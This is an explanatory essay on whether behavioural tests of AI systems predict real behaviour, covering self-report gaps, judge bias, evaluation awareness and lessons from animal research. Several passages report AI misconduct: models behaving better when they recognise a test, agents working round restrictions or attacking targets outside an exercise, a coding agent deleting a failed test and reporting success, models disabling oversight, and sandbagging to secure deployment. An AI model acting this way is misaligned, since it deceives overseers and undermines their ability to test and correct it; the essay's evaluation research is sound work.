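A model family can look uniform only because a category is broad. Pei and colleagues classified all three of their Qwen models as ISTJ, but 11 of the 18 models overall had that type. Three models picked at random would all be ISTJ about 20% of the time. Meta's two Llama models had different types from each other, as did OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20b.

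A model's exact version is a far better behavioural category than a dog's breed, because copies of the same version have identical weights and differ only in their instructions, settings and harness, while dogs of the same breed are different individuals. The developer's name is most useful before a new model has been tested, when it gives reason to expect the model to share traits that its predecessors had in common. Once the model has been tested, its own results should count for more than the developer's name.

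### Score, probability or label

A score with its margin of error is the best default. It lets readers with different needs apply their own cutoffs, and it doesn't exaggerate small differences. For example, Qwen3's reactivity of 0.201 misses the "anchored" category by only about 0.001, which the category code alone would hide.

A probability of membership suits cases where the category matters but the evidence is uncertain. The system in the invented example gave up 20 of 90 correct answers, just above the 20% cutoff. If all true drop rates were equally likely beforehand, the probability that its true rate exceeds 20% is about 73%. Taking the reference group into account would lower this figure, because most of the other systems gave up fewer correct answers. A probability also suits flags for rare dispositions, because people would act differently on "30% likely to be dangerous" than on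 "flagged as dangerous".

The probability needed to justify acting on a flag depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a false alarm does harm F and a missed case does harm M, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the flag is right exceeds F/(F + M). If missing a dangerous system is four times as bad as running extra tests on a harmless one, the threshold for further testing is 20%, and a flag that is right 30% of the time justifies the tests. Withdrawing a harmless product does much more harm than testing it further. If it is as bad as missing a dangerous system, the threshold for withdrawal is 50%, and the same flag doesn't justify it.

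A plain description is safer than a diagnosis until someone has tested the proposed cause. For example, an engineer who reads "asked no questions about 76 ambiguous instructions" learns what was observed, without any suggestion that the training was at fault.

A label makes sense when someone has to make a yes-or-no decision, the intended use justifies the cutoff, and the result is far from that cutoff. A hospital that allows a drop rate of 5% can reject a system with a rate of 22%. If the rate were 6%, the hospital would need to test the system on more questions before deciding.

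## Whether test results predict behaviour outside the test

A hospital that rejects a system for dropping 22% of its correct answers in a test assumes that the system would also give way to callers. Researchers can check this assumption by measuring the same disposition with a different method, such as ratings of ordinary conversations, and comparing the results. They can also check that the score is distinct from other traits, especially general ability. The most direct check is to use the score to predict how each system will behave in later use, then compare the predictions with what happens. Psychologists call these convergent, discriminant and predictive evidence. Predictive evidence matters most to the hospital, but it takes the longest to collect, and most studies collect only convergent evidence.

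### What models report about themselves

The easiest second method is to ask the system about its own behaviour. Questionnaires written for people often work differently in models, so the questionnaire itself could cause a mismatch between a model's answers and its behaviour. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using a questionnaire about things that language models do.

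Contreras listed 12 tendencies known to vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers, and wrote 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and five short scenarios with four options for each tendency, 300 items in total. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis of the rated statements reduced them to 100 and produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Responsiveness means adapting to the user and engaging with the request. Deference means keeping to the request and withholding judgement. Guardedness means refusing when a request is ambiguous, boldness means offering original and confident opinions, and verbosity means adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help.

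The questionnaire is excellent by the usual standards. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.93 and 0.97 for the five factors. The same factors appeared in both halves of the data and when Contreras excluded any one developer's models, though the verbosity factor was reproduced poorly without OpenAI's.

To test behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts that gave the models a chance to show these tendencies without asking for them. Each of the 25 models answered every prompt five times, which produced 2,500 samples. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the samples on the five factors. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the whole set, except that no judge rated models from its own developer. The table shows the correlations across the models.

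| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges agreed fairly well about how the models behave, but the models' self-descriptions were almost unrelated to people's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick's self-description was slightly less guarded than average, while people rated the model almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

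Noise in the human ratings can't explain this. If two measures have reliabilities r_x and r_y, their correlation can't be expected to exceed √(r_x r_y). The human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of nearly 0.8, but the actual figure was −0.14. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, because a model that calls itself careful on all 30 occasions has given a perfectly reliable answer whether or not it is careful.

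Contreras suggests that training gives models a consistent way of describing themselves as helpful assistants but doesn't make their behaviour match. The study didn't test this explanation. Alternatively, models may answer questionnaires in a way that is specific to questionnaires. The scenarios and the rated statements covered the same 12 tendencies, but the models' rankings on the two were unrelated (r = −0.07), so the self-reports did not even agree with each other.

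Verbosity is a partial exception, perhaps because it is easy to observe. But models with higher self-reported verbosity did not write noticeably more words (r = 0.12). With only 25 models, some of them related, the uncertainty intervals for individual factors are wide, and the one for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The interval for the average over the five factors is narrower, from −0.07 to 0.18.

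Zhao and colleagues compared their six behavioural factors with models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire. They matched four of the factors to questionnaire traits with similar meanings. Extraversion and the Energetic factor correlated at 0.07, and conscientiousness and the Planful factor at 0.12. Agreeableness and the Responsible factor correlated at −0.20, although their names suggest a positive correlation. Zhao and colleagues cite a typical correlation of about 0.30 between people's self-reported traits and matching behaviour.

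The contrast with people is less certain than it appears from these numbers. The reported p-values imply a sample of about 64 models, which puts the 95% interval for extraversion at roughly −0.18 to 0.31, just wide enough to include the human figure. The Responsible factor mostly counts words such as "we" and "please", so an agreeable model could score low on it. Contreras's result is the stronger of the two because people rated the same five tendencies that the questionnaire covered.

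### When AI judges and self-reports agree

For responsiveness, Contreras's questionnaire had a correlation of 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who checked it against AI judges alone might have concluded that it works.

Part of this difference may be due to noise, since the judges rated about 100 samples per model and people rated only about 12. Correcting for the noise raises the human figure to 0.26, which is still about half the judges' figure. Contreras also considered whether one underlying trait could explain all three measures. If it did, the correlation between self-report and people's ratings should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed 0.18 is lower, but with only 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just significant (p = 0.04), in a single test without correction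 for the other factors. This difference is a reason to distrust such checks, but it does not yet establish a bias.

If the bias is real, one plausible cause is that the judges and the tested models learned similar ideas of what a good assistant sounds like. A model would then describe itself in those terms, and a judge would give credit for the same style. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the agreement, because the correlation between self-report and judges rose to 0.67 when Contreras removed their effects. Checking that three judges agree wouldn't reveal the bias, because all three may share it.

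The judges' ratings of verbosity show a more familiar bias. They correlated with word count at 0.87, while people's ratings correlated with it at 0.44. A long answer is not verbose if the question needs that length, and people seem to allow for this more than the judges do.

The wording of a judge's instructions also affects the scores. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) had one judge model assess the same systems under 12 different prompts. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that counted as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation across models came from rephrasing alone. If a team scores its test with one judging prompt and its real conversations with another, a difference of 20 percentage points may come from the prompts rather than the system.

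Published safety tests have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares tests of harmful output, each with its own prompts and scoring rules. The average unsafe score was 0.97 on ForbiddenQuestions and 0.20 on JailbreakBench. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any real answer as unsafe, and it gave similarly high scores to answers to other tests' prompts. On JailbreakBench, an answer must contain usable harmful detail to count as unsafe. Two tests can therefore produce different rates of misbehaviour for the same model because their criteria differ, so a useful further check is whether they at least rank models similarly.

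### Studies with better agreement

Serapio-García and colleagues (2025), cited by Contreras, reported much closer agreement, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between the personality scores of the largest models and established human measures. When they instructed models to take on particular personalities, the models' writing also changed as expected.

These results don't contradict Contreras's, because the comparisons are different. Two questionnaires can agree closely without either predicting behaviour. Instructions also create agreement. If an experimenter tells a model to be very shy, then moderately shy, then outgoing, its questionnaire answers and its conversation will both change with the instruction and so correlate strongly. The close match that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found between instructed and measured risk-taking also came from instructions. It shows that the test responds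 to the disposition, but not that the test can rank uninstructed models.

Contreras describes a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues replaced general statements with concrete situations, which narrowed the gap between self-report and behaviour but did not close it. One model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire and 5 out of 5 in a scenario. The best agreement in Contreras's own data, 0.51, is between people and AI judges, who both looked at what the models wrote. A behavioural test also measures what models do rather than how they describe themselves, so it has a better chance than a questionnaire of predicting behaviour outside the test, but researchers still have to show that its situations resemble the ones that matter.

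### Whether the score is distinct from ability

A test can also predict behaviour for the wrong reason. Suppose scores on a caution test correlate at 0.5 with careful conduct in real use, and both correlate at 0.7 with general ability. Holding ability constant leaves

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.02,

so the caution test adds almost nothing to an ability test that the customer may already have.

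Safety tests may measure capability rather than safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audits tests of agent safety and lists their correlations with capability among its firmest findings. It also reports a scoring fault in R-Judge, a test in which models label 571 records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Of these records, 52.7% are unsafe. The test uses the F1 score, which combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe records found. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give that program 0.5, the same as guessing.

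Combining scores for different dispositions causes a similar problem. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a new test of whether models refuse harmful requests with a combined safety score from older tests. The two rankings of models were unrelated (rank correlation −0.04). The combined score included tests of both refusal and content moderation, and some models that refused 98% to 99% of harmful requests scored only about 42% on content moderation. *SSP-Bench* recommends reporting refusal and content moderation scores separately.

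### Recognising a test

An AI system may act differently if it recognises a test, just as people often behave better when they know someone is watching. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It could undermine every kind of evidence described so far, since two tests may agree only because the system recognises both.

Many tests are easy for AI systems to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave GPT-5.2 complete records and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A system that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being tested in 1.2%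 and 26.8% of samples, compared with about 0.02% in real conversations.

Newer models more often say that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found such remarks in 41% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 28% at the high setting. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed to some degree between test prompts and real ones in all six models examined.

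It is much less clear how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs normally and in 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The figures for Fable 5.1 were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites researchers who found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, and others who found that such changes had little effect on models' answers. In one study, the direction of the effect differed between models.

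An experiment at OpenAI may explain some of this disagreement. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents reacted to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. An agent might, for instance, treat a blocked command as a puzzle that the testers want it to solve. Recognising a test can therefore make a system look worse as well as better, depending on how it interprets the test's purpose.

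Developers can look separately at the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test. OpenAI did this after replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour overall, and about 57% fewer in the tasks where neither model showed signs of awareness. This is mildly reassuring, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it hasn't noticed a test. In one of Apollo Research's tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, yet Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed signs of awareness and Apollo had three days for testing. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment because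 the model seemed to recognise the test.

cheema argues that the goal should be evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test. This is a better target than unawareness, since a capable system will probably notice some tests however carefully people build them. To measure it, a team has to vary what the system believes and compare its behaviour. Counting how often it mentions a test is not enough.

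### Training towards the test

A test result can also stop predicting behaviour elsewhere because the developer has trained the system on cases similar to those in the test. Suppose a developer trains a system on thousands of conversations in which a user says "I'm fairly sure that's wrong" and the system keeps its correct answer. Its drop rate on the scripted test might fall from 22% to 3%. If it has learned only to resist that sentence, it will still drop a correct answer when a caller says "my sister is a nurse and she disagrees".

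In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that training older Claude models on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not their results in separate audits. Training on less similar material worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. An improved score is therefore better evidence of behaviour outside the test when the training material was very different from the test.

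A model can behave differently in a test than outside it even when its developer hasn't trained it on the test items. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that models may act more safely in tests after learning about such tests in training, even if the models never mention the tests.

The simplest precaution is to write new tests after training. OpenAI did this for part of its assessment of Astra. In one new test, agents met a restriction, such as a denied request for access. Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%. Another test gave agents extremely hard security exercises with a forbidden shortcut available. Astra never tried the shortcut, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55% of runs. OpenAI had penalised cheating in training but had not built training cases to resemble this second test.

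New items from the same developer may still miss failures that another organisation's tests would find. Astra had a perfect record in one test of keeping within bounds. The UK AI Security Institute then gave it simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute adds that Astra often considered whether the exercise was simulated, and doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions.

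### Comparisons with real use

Very few studies compare a model's behavioural scores before release with its behaviour afterwards. The study by Williams and colleagues is the most detailed. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same grader counted them in real conversations with the new model. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, and applied the method retrospectively to earlier releases. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

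Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor worked about as well. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but no more accurate on average. It was more useful where behaviour had changed, and was more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

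The study also includes a rare check on a conventional safety test, a collection of difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly. Williams and colleagues asked whether its scores correctly predicted if a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the test was right 7 times (54%) and the simulation 12 times (92%). Thirteen cases are too few for a firm verdict on such tests, but guessing would be expected to get about 7 right.

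The largest error involved a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error remained when the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, so changes in users were not the main cause. The simulated environment differed from the real one, for example in how the tools worked. If the researchers had reproduced the real environment perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The same kind of error can occur in a behavioural test that runs a model in a different harness from the product's.

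One weakness is that the same grader produced both the predictions and the outcomes. If it wrongly labels polite hedging as deception, it will do so before and after release, and the two rates will still agree. OpenAI had validated its graders earlier, but blind human ratings of the outcomes would be stronger evidence. The method also can't replace scripted tests of rare situations, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

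Outsiders can use a version of this method with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat predictions were right about which one would misbehave more.

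Among Hsu and Arnesen's six models, the drop in performance during tests was largest for those that most often misunderstood what a test was for. Because the drop was uneven, the tests could rank some models wrongly and mislead a customer choosing between them. In an account of its safeguards for long-running agents, OpenAI reports that improvements on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. Such tests are likely to resemble real use, but one developer's report of improvement doesn't show how accurately the scores predict behaviour.

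Data on real behaviour are becoming easier to obtain. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe overstatement of success and severe evasion of monitoring each occurred in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the tests as converted. Researchers could now test the same agents for honest reporting and see whether those with worse scores overstated their success more often in real sessions.

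### A design for one trait

A study of how readily systems drop correct answers when users object could settle whether test results for that trait predict behaviour outside the test. It would need a chat service that offers many models and assigns consenting users to them at random. Without random assignment, one model might drop fewer correct answers only because its users object less forcefully.

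Before the service opens, each system takes the scripted objection test in the harness that the service will use. It also continues a set of real conversations from another service, each cut off just after a user objects to a correct answer. People outside the developers' companies write a third set of items after all the systems have finished training. The team also measures each system's ability and how often it accepts a justified correction, then publishes a predicted drop rate for every system.

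Over the following months, the team collects conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer without good reason. An AI classifier can find likely cases, but people who know neither the model nor its score decide whether the first answer was correct and whether the system abandoned it. They also read a random sample of the conversations the classifier did not flag. If a system abandons its correct answer in 20% of 400 cases, the standard error is 2 percentage points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 7 points across systems, the reliability of the outcome is about 0.92.

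Testing enough systems is harder. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 30 independent systems, and a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. Contreras's 25 models came from only 17 developers, so even 30 unrelated systems would be difficult to find. A study of 30 systems could detect a strong link between test results and behaviour in use, but would probably miss a weak one.

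The test should predict the real rates better than ability alone does, and better than the previous version's rate does, if there is one. If it doesn't, the different sets of items help show why.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The continued conversations predict real use and the scripted items don't | The script is unrealistic, or the systems recognise it |
| Some systems do much better on the old scripted items than on the new ones | Their developers trained towards the test |
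| The prediction disappears when ability is held constant | The test mostly measures ability |
| The test ranks systems correctly but its rates are too high | The ranking is usable, but a cutoff needs adjusting |

The adjustment in the last row is simple if the relation is roughly a straight line. Suppose the drop rate in use is 1 percentage point plus 0.3 times the rate in the test. A system that drops 22% of its answers in the test would then drop 7.6% in use, and a hospital that tolerates 5% in use could accept any system scoring up to about 13% in the test. The hospital would first have to check that the relation holds for its own callers, who may be more frightened or more insistent than the users of a chat service.

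## What carries over from animal behaviour research and what does not

Until someone runs such a study, AI testers have to rely on careful design. A test made for humans can miss an ability that another kind of subject has, or suggest one that it lacks. Animal researchers have designed tests for subjects unlike themselves for more than a century, and Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that AI researchers should borrow methods from animal research.

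Several tests now suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects, but researchers concluded from early experiments that they couldn't. In those experiments, the experimenter put a treat in a small container, moved the container behind a screen, left the treat there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat. Later work found that the container had distracted them and that they were following it instead of the treat.

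Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s, tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and many scientists believed that he could calculate. He was actually watching people for unconscious signs that it was time to stop. Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in image-recognition networks that named objects as accurately as people but failed on pictures with changes too small for a person to notice. The networks had relied mostly on textures and patterns.

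### Remedies for both mistakes

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained the horse Hans's apparent ability to do arithmetic. When Pfungst hid the questioner's face from Hans, or chose a questioner who didn't know the answer, Hans failed. These controls kept the arithmetic the same and removed only the questioner's cue.

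Huyut's simulated bank may contain a cue of this kind, because customers pleaded only when the rules required a refusal. An assistant could refuse correctly by treating pleading as a sign that a request is forbidden, without checking the rules. A control for this would be a customer who pleads for something the rules allow.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) uses ape language research as an example of a field that lacked controls. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers raised chimpanzees much like children, taught them sign language and noted their most impressive signs, such as "water bird" for a swan. They rarely asked how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting him. One of Nim's sentences,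 16 signs long, was only a string of requests for an orange. Nim may simply have learned that more signing brought the treat sooner.

Morgan's canon is the rule that nobody should attribute a behaviour to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Cherep and colleagues recount that the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed it in response to the naturalist George Romanes, who had interpreted animals by imagining what he would do in their place. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar need for caution in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want. In one study they describe, researchers prompted models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and then revealed that the developers wanted something else. Some models took unethical steps, such as disabling an oversight mechanism. Obedience to the forceful instruction could explain this just as well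 as scheming. Running the same conflict without that instruction would help to separate the two explanations.

Morgan's canon is a good reason to test the duller explanation, but it is less helpful when nobody knows which explanation is simpler. *After 150 years of watching* (Abdai and Miklósi, 2022) discusses experiments in which dogs look for hidden food and can follow cues from either a person who saw where it was hidden or one who did not. They choose the informed person about 65% to 75% of the time. A dog could do this by attributing knowledge to the person, working out the person's line of sight or reacting to a turn of the head. People who took the same test also explained their choices in ways that suggested different strategies. Abdai and Miklósi add that supposedly simple mechanisms may require very complex computation. It is similarly unclear whether adapting a remembered passage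 requires a simpler mechanism in a language model than reasoning afresh.

Researchers also have to give each kind of subject a fair chance. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. Models have got sums with long numbers wrong partly because the tokens split the digits awkwardly. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* cites a study in which splitting numbers from right to left greatly improved the results.

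This kind of fairness conflicts with the requirement that a system and its reference group take the same test. In Mitchell's work on visual puzzles, people saw coloured grids, while the models received the colours as digits. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. One model's rule used the numerical values of the colour codes, which people couldn't see. When the models received images instead, they did badly, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then misjudged the size of the grid. Testing only with text could overstate the models' ability to reason abstractly, and testing only with images could understate it. A team that adapts a test to its subjects should run the systems in both formats and report the difference.

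A test that fails to find a behaviour needs to be interpreted as carefully as one that finds it. The primatologist Frans de Waal, whom Cherep and colleagues cite, warned against treating a lack of evidence as evidence of absence. In safety testing, this warning applies when a system shows no misbehaviour. A system that misbehaves in none of 100 runs could still misbehave about 3% of the time in that situation, and more often in others.

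Mitchell combines these remedies into six principles. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in other subjects, test rival explanations, vary the test items, investigate how a subject reaches its answers, separate competence from performance, and study errors and negative results. She illustrates the value of persistence with a 2007 study in which infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When the puppet bounced in both kinds of scene, the preference disappeared. The original lead author disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell says such exchanges are rare in AI research.

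### Individuals and populations

In a test of dogs, each subject is one dog, but it is less obvious what counts as one subject in a test of AI systems. *Is this machine playing?*, for example, tested 13 agents that all ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, and started with the same files on the same virtual island. Every hour the software cleared the conversation and restored the island, but each agent kept the notes it had written. All the agents except Agent 12 wrote down how to get onto the raised platforms by combining a jump with a move, and Agent 12 never got onto one.

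Because the notes last, it makes more sense to count the 13 runs as 13 individuals that share their weights. They would have been repeated measurements of one individual if the software had deleted the notes too. A team could measure how much the agents' histories matter by restarting each agent several times from its saved notes. Since the weights are identical, the ICC between agents would then reflect differences in their notes.

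A model version is more like an inbred mouse strain, whose members are genetically almost identical, than like a species. It has no wild population to sample from, so the team has to decide what to average over, and the decision can change the result. Suppose nine of ten models abandon 10% of their correct answers under pressure and the tenth abandons 40%, but the tenth handles 80% of all conversations. A developer comparing products needs the average over models, which is 13%, while a regulator concerned about the public needs the average over conversations, which is 34%.

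### What replaces hunger and fear

Animal experiments usually rely on a motive that the experimenter can control. Cherep and colleagues mention the psychologist Clark Hull's theory that deprivation creates needs, which create drives to act. A hungry rat will work for food, and the experimenter can test whether a hungrier one works harder. In Bugaud's rodent tests for language models, the reward is a number instead of food. The number affects behaviour only if the model's training or instructions lead it to seek high numbers, so a model may score badly because it ignored the reward. Adding a second condition that states the goal outright would help distinguish ignoring the reward from being unable to learn.

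Fear tests are also hard to adapt to language models. A loud crash startles a dog regardless of what it has been told, but a threat to a language model usually consists of words in its prompt. Summerfield and colleagues describe a model that did worse on a test after learning that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. It may have been trying to secure its deployment, or it may have read the sentence as a hint about the score people wanted. An experimenter could attach the same 50% limit to something trivial, such as which folder the results go into. If the model still did worse, the hint would be the better explanation.

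Each agent on the island had an instruction file with the description that it was naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring, so the agents' exploration is weak evidence that curiosity comes from the model's weights. The researchers also ran five agents with a shorter general prompt instead of this file, and a claim about the model's own curiosity should rest on runs like those.

### Subjects that have read about the test

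Unlike a rat in a maze, a language model may have learned about the test in advance, from thousands of pages on trust games and obedience experiments that describe what participants usually do and how researchers interpret it. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) warn in *Machine Psychometrics* that systems can pick up the style of a careful answer without the disposition to be careful. For example, a system may write "I may be wrong" and still be just as ready to make claims it can't support.

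One precaution is to change a familiar test so that the familiar answer is wrong. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with letter puzzles, such as what pqrs becomes if abc becomes abd, by inventing alphabets with the letters in a different order. People solved the new puzzles about as well as the old ones, while the GPT models of the time did much worse. A test of cooperation could likewise keep the usual story but change the payoffs so that the "cooperative" move harms both players. A system that still makes that move may be repeating the usual response to the story, since a system that takes the other player's result into account should avoid it.

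### Development and selection

*Formal Raising* (2026) traces the idea of machine development to Alan Turing, who attributed an adult mind to its initial state, its education and its other experience. He proposed building a child-like program and educating it. The nearest counterpart to that education today is training, during which developers can save a model's weights at intervals and test each copy, much as a breeder tests a dog at several ages.

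The comparison with dogs no longer holds after a model is released. A dog keeps changing, but a model's weights stay fixed until someone retrains it. An agent's notes may still grow. A developer may also train a new version from scratch, in which case predicting its behaviour from its predecessor's is more like predicting a dog's behaviour from a relative's than from the same dog's earlier behaviour.

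Developers' choices about which models to keep and build on are a looser counterpart to evolution. Dog breeding shows a risk of selecting by test score. *Temperament and personality in dogs (Canis familiaris)* (Jones and Gosling, 2005) describes a guide-dog programme that used selective breeding. Puppies' test scores rose, but the share of adults that became successful guide dogs did not rise to match. A developer that repeatedly chooses the candidate model with the best behavioural score could likewise raise scores without a matching improvement in how its models behave in use, even if it never trains them on the test items.

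Selection also makes the function of a behaviour harder to determine in models. A biologist can ask how a behaviour helped an animal's ancestors survive. A model's habit may have earned reward in training, or it may be a by-product that nobody noticed, so the habit's existence is not evidence that it serves a purpose.

### What copies, resets and records make possible

AI systems also remove some long-standing obstacles in animal research, though each advantage has a limit.

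| Advantage | Difficulty with animals | Remaining limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | One animal has to take every test, so early tests can affect later ones | More copies don't mean more models |
| Resets | Animals remember, tire and age between sessions | A fresh copy may not behave like one with weeks of memory |
| Complete records | Observers miss things, and nobody can watch the event again | Coders can still disagree about what they see |
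| Cheap repetition | Samples are often small | Many runs in one harness may not represent another |

Abdai and Miklósi give examples of why animals are hard to compare fairly. Captive chimpanzees and human children differ in age, experience and social life as well as in species, so a difference in their results has many possible causes. With AI systems, an experimenter can hold the instructions, tools and memory constant and change only the model. Abdai and Miklósi want to use this control to help animal research, by building artificial agents and comparing their problem-solving directly with that of animals.

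The island study went further by removing a single belief from an agent and comparing it with an otherwise identical agent, which cannot be done with animals. Throwing the island's rock hard enough produced extra cubes, and agent 2 had recorded this in its notes. The researchers copied the agent, erased every mention of the technique from the copy and gave both versions an hour to build as many towers of five blocks as they could. The original built an average of six towers and the edited copy two, while their results on three other tasks did not differ significantly. Agent 7's notes contained the false claim that blocks could not be stacked reliably by placing them, and erasing it made the agent build taller towers.

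Such experiments are also cheap. The researchers estimate that all the runs in the paper cost about $8,000.

### How well dog tests predict

These methods do not predict animals' behaviour well, which makes them less attractive to borrow. Jones and Gosling reviewed 51 studies of dog temperament and found that very few reported any measure of reliability. In studies that gave figures for agreement between observers, their ratings correlated at 0.60 on average. Only two usable studies had tested dogs twice, and the average correlation between the two tests was 0.45.

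The evidence on validity was better for adult dogs than for puppies. Jones and Gosling collected correlations between test results and other measures of the same trait, such as later behaviour or owners' ratings. The average was 0.43 for adults and 0.14 for puppies. If both measures are normally distributed, an adult dog in the upper half on the test has about a 64% chance of being in the upper half on the other measure. For a puppy the chance is 54%, little better than guessing. Jones and Gosling put typical correlations between personality and behaviour in people at 0.20 to 0.30.

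These averages hide large differences between traits. Measures of fearfulness correlated at about 0.45 and measures of activity at only 0.06. One shelter study also gives reason to doubt that the tests measured separate traits. The average correlation was 0.36 between measures that should have been related and 0.37 between measures that should have been unrelated.

Later research also finds that young dogs are harder to assess. *Assistance dog candidate selection based on temperament* (Pijnenburg, 2025), a master's thesis, cites a 2013 meta-analysis of 31 studies, which found that dogs behave more consistently over time after 12 months of age than before. Pijnenburg also tested how candidate assistance dogs react to sudden events, such as a metal box of marbles hitting the floor. Thirteen dogs took the test at both 6 and 13 months. For five aspects of reactivity, the correlations between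 their scores at the two ages ranged from −0.05 to 0.31, and none was significant.

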